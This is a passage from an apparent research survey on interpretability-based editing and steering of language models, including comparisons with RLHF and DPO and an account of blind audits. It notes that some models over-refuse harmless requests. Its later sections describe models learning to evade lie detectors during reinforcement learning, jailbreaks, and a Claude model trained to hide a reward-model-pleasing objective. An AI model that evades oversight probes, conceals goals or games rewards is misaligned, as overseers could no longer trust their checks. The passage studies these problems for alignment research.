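Unlearning may work better when it targets the right parts of a model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which parts to train. Some methods chose parts mainly by how strongly they affected the output. Another chose the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject, which the researchers identified by studying the model's intermediate steps. Unlearning in these lookup layers held up better when the researchers changed the form of the question, and it was harder to reverse by retraining. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who studied a different way of locating facts and mostly had a different aim. An editor can insert a new answer at many points in the model's computation, but removing an old one requires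 changing the place that stores it. Guo and colleagues' results show that targeting the lookup layers worked better than the other methods, but not that it removed the information.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the model's weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

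In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reconstructs what happened from the published logs. Astra could run code on the weights and had 50 forward passes on practice problems. It found that the model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and traced the repetition to one direction that the MLP blocks of two layers were writing into the residual stream. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent. Scores on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent, as expected if the repetition had been spoiling answers of every kind.

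Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit added no mathematical skill. Qwen's developers warn of the loops in the model's documentation. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent once the tester switched off long reasoning mode, which is off by default. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

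The edit was based on some understanding of the mechanism. Astra had identified a specific fault and a direction linked to it, and removing the direction greatly reduced the fault, which is good evidence that the direction helps to cause it. But this is far from identifying a circuit, because it doesn't explain what normally produces the direction or why the direction makes the model repeat itself. After the edit, a third of the answers still ran to the limit. Maier also notes that nobody compared the edit with simpler remedies, such as removing a direction found with standard interpretability tools. Each allowance of forward passes had only one run, and the mathematics score reached just 14.1 per cent with 25 passes instead of 50.

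Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a skilled human researcher could have done the same work. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, distinguishes reading weights unaided from analysing them with code, and the Qwen edit relied on code. Another experiment suggests that this difference matters. Given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify a model trained to flatter its users. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it chose correctly in all three pairs, though guessing would achieve that one time in eight.

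## Experiments that edit activations while the model runs

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch it off, vary its strength or use it on only some prompts, none of which is easy with a weight edit. Steering doesn't require knowing the circuit, but many methods begin by picking a location in the model. Researchers often treat successful steering there as evidence that the location holds the behaviour.

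### Adding a vector

The most studied method is contrastive activation addition. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied it to multiple-choice questions. The model reads each question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer token in one layer. Then

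v = average activation with the first kind of answer − average activation with the second kind

steered activation = activation + λ × v

Suppose the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so v is (2, −1). A new prompt gives the activation (1, 1). With λ = 1 the steered activation is (3, 0), which is close to values the model produces without steering. With λ = 5 it is (11, −4), which may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. A higher λ usually makes the behaviour stronger until the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, so researchers look for the highest λ that still gives readable text.

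### Steering with one learned feature

A sparse autoencoder offers ready-made directions, one for each feature. To change a feature with direction d from its current activation z to a chosen value c, a researcher adds

(c − z) × d

If a feature for French text has an activation of 2 and the target is 5, the edit adds 3 × d, where d is the feature's direction. If the activation is already 5, the edit adds nothing. A vector made from averages adds the same amount every time.

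The two kinds of vector also go wrong in different ways. An average difference includes everything that separates the two sets of examples, so if the honest answers are also shorter, the vector may shorten answers too. A single feature may be cleaner, but it may cover only part of a concept, and its label usually describes the text that activates it, not the effect of increasing it. Single features have not done well as a general way to control models. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) note in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that both prompting and fine-tuning did better in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark.

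### Steering towards truthful answers

An early success came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each head they trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3 per cent of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output by

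α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength. They settled on α = 15, a shift of 15 standard deviations.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would get full marks for truthfulness alone. Editing activations raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. As α increased, the score rose and then fell, partly because the model gave more "no comment" replies. In LLaMA itself, editing along directions found from 5 per cent of the questions raised the score from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent. Putting example answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5 per cent, and combining the two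 methods raised it to 51.4 per cent.

Shifting the heads in a random direction had almost no effect, and shifting all 1,024 heads worked less well than shifting a selected few. These results seemed to suggest that a small group of heads handles truthfulness, although Li and colleagues did not claim to understand the mechanism. They also noted that a constant shift can be added to the model's bias terms, which would make the steering a permanent weight edit.

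### The random-heads experiment

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment on Alpaca with the 16 heads that had the most accurate probes.

1. They applied the original method to the chosen heads and to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no noticeable effect.
2. They suspected that this comparison was unfair, because the same activations had determined both the choice of heads and the shifts. Where a probe is inaccurate, the estimated shift may be mostly noise, so a poor result could come from a bad edit and not from an unsuitable head.
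3. To find the best possible edit, they trained one on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, using a relative of DPO called IPO. As an upper limit, they trained a rank-one LoRA on the attention output matrices throughout the model. They describe this as fine-tuning the full model, although it changes only those matrices.
4. They then restricted the trained edit to the 16 chosen heads, which did about as well as the upper limit. Random sets of 16 heads often did just as well.
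5. Finally, they drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched the upper limit, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the model stores the behaviour there. As with factual edits, a well-trained signal can enter the residual stream at many points. The last step gives a rough idea of how weak the evidence is. Even if editing the head that stored truthfulness were certain to succeed, a success would favour that head over a randomly drawn one by only 24 to 5, and there are 1,023 other heads.

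The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit isn't sufficient evidence that a behaviour is localised. The experiment doesn't show that behaviours are never localised. If equally well-trained edits had failed at random heads, success at the chosen heads would have been much stronger evidence.

### Replies open to a defender of localisation

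A trained edit may create a route that the unedited model never uses, and the noise problem affects the simple averages in step 1, so neither test is conclusive. A defender could still argue that the averages are the better test because they come from the model's own activations, and the chosen heads clearly did better in that test.

The trained edits were also less local than they seemed. Wang and Veitch restricted which heads an edit could write to, but the edit's strength on each input depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A "single-head" edit could therefore use information from the other 31. Repeating the experiment with a fixed strength would show how much this affected the results.

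Another possibility is that many heads carry the same information. If five in 24 is typical, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work, though the sample is small. This would explain the results, but it would mean abandoning the claim that a small, identifiable group is responsible. Monitoring truthfulness by watching 16 heads could still miss changes elsewhere that alter the answers.

Trained edits to the chosen heads still scored slightly better than trained edits to random heads on multiple-choice questions, which are graded by comparing the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The chosen heads may therefore have some special connection with how the model ranks true and false statements, if not with what it writes. Wang and Veitch mention this possibility but don't consider the result rigorous evidence for it.

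### Whether the model computes with the edited value

A stricter test of whether an edit changed a stored value is to check whether the model uses the new value correctly in later steps. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One version of the task is equivalent to tracking the position of a square tile as it is rotated and turned over.

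The researchers changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In the tile task, the model then applied the next move to the edited state 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edited state and changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is much better evidence than a changed answer alone, because an edit that only pushed the model towards one output would not produce the correct results for different moves.

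Shih and colleagues tested ordinary steering in Llama on a prompt with scrambled English-to-Spanish examples. At one layer, they added a vector built from the outputs of selected heads on correct prompts. They did the same in Qwen for changing verbs from present to past. The vectors were effective, but they were 26 times as large as the natural difference in activations between scrambled and correct prompts in Llama, and 77 times as large in Qwen. Vectors scaled down to the natural size did very little. Copying in the real activation from a correct prompt at that layer also did very little, giving less than 2 per cent of the improvement from copying at that layer and every remaining one.

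In these two cases, steering worked without recreating the state the model normally uses. The researchers chose them because steering was especially strong there, so the results don't show how common this is. The 15-standard-deviation shift for truthfulness suggests the two cases aren't unique.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Reports of steering often give an average effect, which can hide many failures. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input in 40 datasets, covering traits such as flattery and willingness to accept correction. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. Steering worked better in some datasets when the desired answer was labelled A and in others when it was labelled B, even though the examples used to build the steering vector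 had equal numbers of each.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 of these datasets with one model, Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that often pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

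Two measurements helped predict which behaviours would respond to steering. One was whether the difference from each pair of answers pointed the same way as the average difference. The other was how well the two groups of activations separated along the vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of the examples. In a longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. A developer can check both measurements before steering, although the evidence that they help predict success comes from multiple-choice questions.

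### New prompts and tasks

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but their effect was weaker on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a practical drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

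Using a steering vector on a different task can have a larger effect. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles from short questions and then used them for summaries and emails. On the original questions, bullet points and a formal tone were easy to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. In the new tasks, many styles became much weaker, including writing in the second person and using headers, but the style of a tweet became stronger. When they combined vectors, each style became weaker as they added more, up to four at once, with every method they tried.

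A steering vector's effect can depend more on the dataset it is tested on than on the examples used to build it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes steering Gemma 3 12B to acknowledge cues in the prompt when it writes out its reasoning. Vectors from every dataset worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even when they had no effect on the dataset they came from. Testing a vector only on its original dataset is therefore not enough to tell whether it will work on others.

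### Damage to fluency and other behaviour

Macocco and colleagues steered models towards 60 concepts, such as carrots and socks. When steering succeeded, the text often became repetitive. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Perplexity, the usual check for such damage, had no correlation with fluency as scored by another language model, since repetitive text is easy to predict. Studies that relied on perplexity may therefore have missed some of the damage. The proportion of different words in the text tracked fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

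Steering barely worked on the instruction-tuned versions of these models, which still followed the prompt rather than the concept. By contrast, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made steering more accurate on a set of 12 short tasks. The results may differ because a vector for "carrot" competes with a request to describe a place, while a vector for the past tense supplies an instruction that the prompt lacks.

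Steering can change text in unintended ways even when the text stays fluent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

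Many of these effects came from one general shift between long, helpful answers and short ones, but others were harder to guess. Steering the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check measures how similar a new vector is to the one for refusing harmful requests, but low similarity did not indicate that refusals would stay the same. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector would change as it passed through the later layers. These estimates correctly predicted whether major side effects would be increases or decreases in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, so a developer could use them to decide what to test but would still need to run the tests.

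Steering can also reduce a model's general abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 towards honesty lowered its score on the MMLU exam by 16 points. The method was meant to act only on text that its detector classified as dishonest, but the detector classified neutral text that way too. Steering towards compassion with the same method did little damage.

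### A narrow decision that steers well

The most convincing recent success concerns AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave five models a short request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. Each model had to either act or ask one question. Even when only one item matched the request, four of the models asked more than 80 per cent of the time.

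The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separated episodes in which it was about to ask a question from those in which it was about to act. They then changed the activation along that direction at the last token before the reply. This turned 72 to 100 per cent of unnecessary questions into correct actions, depending on the model, in episodes they had not used to find the direction or set the strength of the edit. Edits along random directions changed at most one episode in 74.

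Four of the models already represented the request as unambiguous but asked for clarification anyway. Editing that representation did not change their behaviour, so improving these models' recognition of ambiguity would not have stopped the unnecessary questions.

For practical use, Zavattari and colleagues steered the model only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another indicated that the model was about to ask a question. In simulation, this removed most of the work of supervising the agent while still allowing legitimate questions. An instruction in the prompt increased that work.

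This case was favourable because the model chose at a known token between two replies it already sometimes gave, and because the researchers used the vector in the same small environment it came from. Of the 13 model families they considered, only five both asked too often and sometimes acted directly, so the result provides little evidence about the other eight. Existing ability seems to matter elsewhere too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steering produced the right past tense 82 to 98 per cent of the time across six models, and success on the 12 tasks closely followed how well each model could do them without steering.

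Even here, the edit that worked pushed activations beyond their usual range. Moving the activation only as far as its average when the model acts changed just 12 to 20 per cent of the unnecessary questions in four of the models. Making the change permanent was less reliable. Training a LoRA only in the layers where steering worked gave consistently good results in one model, but ordinary training on the same corrections did better in three others. The researchers had written down two rules in advance to predict which models would respond well, and both failed.

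Applying an edit only where it is relevant may also help when editing facts. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RILKE, a method that trains a small module to alter activations for each fact or group of similar facts. RILKE compares each question's activation with stored examples and uses the closest module if the match is good enough. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. Keeping the modules separate avoids the build-up of changes that ruins many sequential weight edits, and Liu and colleagues report high success on large sets of facts. However, the original fact stays in the weights, so the model can still give the old answer if RILKE fails to match a question.

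## Comparisons with reinforcement learning and other training

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which doesn't require finding the parts responsible. An edit based on a circuit or feature is therefore worth the effort of finding those parts only if it does something better than training does, or does it with fewer resources.

### How preference training works

*YaPO* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the standard way to align language models. It has three steps.

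1. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The result is a set of preference pairs.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. The gap between two scores serves as a prediction of which answer people would pick:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent.

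3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer the model wrote, π(y|x) is the current model's probability of giving that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the original model's. The second term penalises drift from the original model, and β scales the penalty. Suppose an answer has a reward of 3 and the model is now eight times as likely to give it as before. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21, so the answer's net reward is 2.79. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

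Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. The objective in step 3 has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the formula in step 2 gives the DPO loss, which *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) writes out in full. With y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, it is the average of

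−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1.

DPO takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, DPO had a win rate of about 61 per cent with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. But DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both become less likely and a third becomes more likely. When Noam Razin and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to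 33.4 per cent.

In versions that use AI feedback, a language model rather than a person compares the answers in step 1. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then uses similar principles to choose between pairs of answers, and training continues as in RLHF.

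### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took the concepts from the published labels of SAE features. Methods that needed training data got up to 144 examples per concept. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its answer.

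Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero for any of the three makes the score zero. A fluent answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores zero, as does gibberish that mentions it. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in text. The detection figures below are the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

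| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

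The last two rows show that a method can be better at finding without being better at editing. Choosing features with labelled examples made them much better detectors but slightly worse for steering. The simple difference between averages was the best detector but steered poorly.

Prompting had an advantage because developers had already trained these models to follow instructions, and an instruction could describe the task. Prompting does not always work better than steering. In the earlier experiment on agents that ask needless questions, steering helped, while an instruction made the problem worse. AxBench also compared steering with fine-tuning on examples but did not compare it with RLHF.

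### Newer comparisons

In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the published feature labels were poor. They relabelled features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With the new labels, steering scores for several Stack Exchange forums roughly matched AxBench's score for LoRA, though they were still below prompting.

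This is a good defence of the features but a weaker defence of feature steering as a tool. The procedure keeps the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, so it covers only concepts that have a suitable feature. A developer who starts with a concept may not find one. The LoRA score also came from AxBench's own concepts rather than the simpler tags, which made prompting work better too. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products.

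How well steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting on the broadest targets but fell further behind as the targets became more detailed.

The most thorough comparison so far is SteerScope, from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some newer steering methods made the models express a concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those that did had more side effects than prompting on average.

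The next table shows some of their results for the smaller model. The first three columns show changes in marks out of 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
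| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Full fine-tuning reduced relevance more than the best steering method did, so these results don't show that training is generally safer. The sequential-editing experiments don't show this either, since LoRA damaged a model's handling of documents about as much as MEMIT did. A-PSR's success owes less to interpretability than one might expect, because *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced it, trains the intervention to imitate what a prompt does to the model's activations.

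### Data, durability and checking

Simple steering vectors need very little data. In SteerScope, a vector computed as the difference between averages kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more examples to approach their best results. But the simple vector's full effect was small.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gave DPO and several steering methods the same supervision and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. DPO gave the strongest protection and kept improving as the dataset grew. Steering depended more on the quality of the examples, and one method, Flow, was competitive when good examples were scarce.

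Further training on harmless data seems to have undone much of what DPO changed, both good and bad. One jailbreak succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time after DPO and 43.6 per cent after the further training. With Flow, the rate rose less, from 30.8 to 60.2 per cent, but was still higher than DPO's at the end. DPO had also made the model refuse too many harmless requests, with an over-refusal score of 0.277. The further training lowered this to 0.175, close to the base model's 0.169.

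Steering is easier to undo than training. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rate adaptation methods on eight criteria. They give steering good ratings for reversibility and for specificity, meaning that it changes little besides its target. They describe RLHF as reliable but expensive, with effects that are often global. Their specificity rating for steering now seems too high, given SteerScope's results and the dozens of unintended changes that Ong and colleagues measured.

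Developers have to check both steering vectors and fine-tuning mainly by testing the model's behaviour. A steering vector is simpler to study than fine-tuning, which may alter every weight matrix, but inspecting the vector doesn't show how it will affect the model's response to an untested prompt.

### What preference training changes inside a model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared a version of GPT-2 before and after DPO had made it less toxic. The paper identified MLP neurons that write toxic words into the residual stream. DPO hardly changed what these neurons write, but small changes elsewhere shifted the residual stream so that the neurons were less active. The training had bypassed the toxic components without removing them, and the researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by making a few of the neurons easier to activate.

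Yushi Yang and colleagues later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which covered four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. They found that lower activation in toxic neurons explained only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across very many neurons, some promoting toxicity less and others opposing it more. When the researchers imitated these shifts by editing activations directly, toxicity fell further than it had with DPO.

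Both studies suggest that the original ability survives, but they have different consequences for editing. If a few neurons had explained the whole effect, changing only those neurons could have produced the same result. According to the later study, the effect is spread across many neurons, although a single direction in activation space captures much of it. This may partly explain why steering and trained low-rank edits can sometimes match fine-tuning when edits to individual components can't.

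Samyak Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with models trained on artificial tasks. They found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability, and that a little more training could restore the ability. If safety training works this way, that would explain the loss of jailbreak protection after harmless training, though other explanations could also fit.

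Image and video models provide a more direct test. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and fitted fixed steering vectors to reproduce the difference. In one video model, the vectors recovered 111.9 per cent of the improvement, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 69.7 per cent. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two methods. The vectors fell short when ordinary fine-tuning taught a model to draw a subject it couldn't draw before. So reinforcement learning may have mostly brought out abilities that these models already had, which fixed steering vectors can also do. These results don't show whether the same is true of language models that learn long chains of reasoning.

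### Using a model's internals during training

Steering and training can also work together. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They computed each vector as a difference between average activations, as in ordinary steering. When they fine-tuned models on flawed data, the activations shifted along these vectors, and the size of the shift correlated closely with how strongly the trait appeared afterwards.

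To counter an unwanted trait, researchers added its vector to the model during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the malice that fits flawed data, for example, gradient updates do less to build malice into the weights. This method limited unwanted traits and damaged general ability less than steering the finished model away from them.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025), takes the opposite approach and removes the unwanted direction from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without it. In one test, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which is known to make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing the relevant directions cut such answers about tenfold without harming performance on the training task.

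These are among the more promising uses of interpretability for changing behaviour, partly because the researcher needs only a direction that roughly captures a trait, not a circuit. Training then changes the behaviour, but someone must know or discover the unwanted trait before training ends.

Steering can also save money in reinforcement learning. *VSPO* (2026) builds a steering vector from about 200 pairs of examples and reuses it throughout training. The alternatives it considers use a larger model for feedback or rewriting at every step, and one such step costs roughly as much as making the vector. *YaPO* combines steering and training more closely by learning the steering vector itself from preferences, in the space of SAE features.

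### The danger of training against a detector

A developer could go further and use a measurement from inside the model as the reward. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire used probes that detect doubtful claims to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to correct itself. They reported that it made up facts less than half as often.

Many safety researchers are wary of training a model against an interpretability probe. Suppose a probe detects deception and training rewards a low reading. The model can earn the same reward by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way that the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the developer has a deceptive model and can no longer rely on the probe to detect the deception.

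The evidence so far suggests that training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, but that some training choices reduce this risk. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning against one internal detector, several other kinds of detector also failed to catch the model reliably. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training data and found that this could produce either honest models or models that evaded the detector. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85 per cent of the time. The same algorithm produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when the penalty for drifting from the original model was large enough. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so explores less, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detector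 accuracy.

Another precaution is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy reads the new model's answers. Rearranging its own activations then doesn't help the new model evade the detector, though it could still learn to write text that the detector misjudges. Persona vectors and concept ablation avoid the most direct form of the problem because they don't reward the model for a low reading. A developer can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking.

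### What Anthropic's automated researchers used

If knowledge of a model's internals made alignment much easier, we might expect researchers who could use any method to use it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came close to testing this with AI agents. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to fix a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could use any kind of intervention, including steering, but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

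The best methods closed between 26 per cent (flattery) and 96 per cent (exploiting flaws in a reward) of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven failures where experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. However, the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

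Most of the 1,601 methods relied on training. Supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 56 per cent and preference optimisation, such as DPO, in 28 per cent. But 24 per cent also steered or edited activations. For jailbreaks, the agents often combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction linked to refusal. The paper's breakdown of techniques has no category for circuit discovery.

Flattery gives the best view of what the internals contributed, because Chen and colleagues repeated that search with some techniques forbidden.

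| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

In the unrestricted search, 74 per cent of the methods used steering. Typically, the agents steered a copy of the model away from flattery and then trained the original to imitate it, as the winning method did. Changing the training objective made a bigger difference than adding steering. Chen and colleagues attribute the last part of the improvement mainly to steering, but the more restricted searches also did not allow preference optimisation or model merging, and each search ran only once.

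The winning method for deception used interpretability differently, to choose which weights to train. It trained only the attention weights and left the MLP blocks alone because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. It closed 82 per cent of the gap, but nobody tested whether this choice of weights was the reason.

Training had side effects here as well. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, and the check for lost abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. In a longer search on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected the method with the highest safety score because the model had begun refusing harmless requests. That method had closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner.

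They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent in the released model. Sonnet 5's result came from training alone, because the rules allowed the agents to create only training data.

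## Blind audits and investigations of deployed models

Anthropic's automated researchers knew which failure they had to fix, but people who check a new model before its release usually don't know which failures it has. Researchers simulate this situation with blind audits, in which one group trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the flaw, so they can score the investigators' answers. When a real model misbehaves, nobody knows the right answer, and investigators can only collect evidence for possible explanations.

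An investigation can detect a property of a model, explain its cause, or lead to a repair, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a monitor may detect that a model is lying without showing why, and knowing why doesn't by itself stop the lying.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, whether or not that was good for the user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training.

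1. The researchers trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

To win, a team had to find the objective behind all of the model's odd behaviours. An investigator who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe had found only one of those behaviours.

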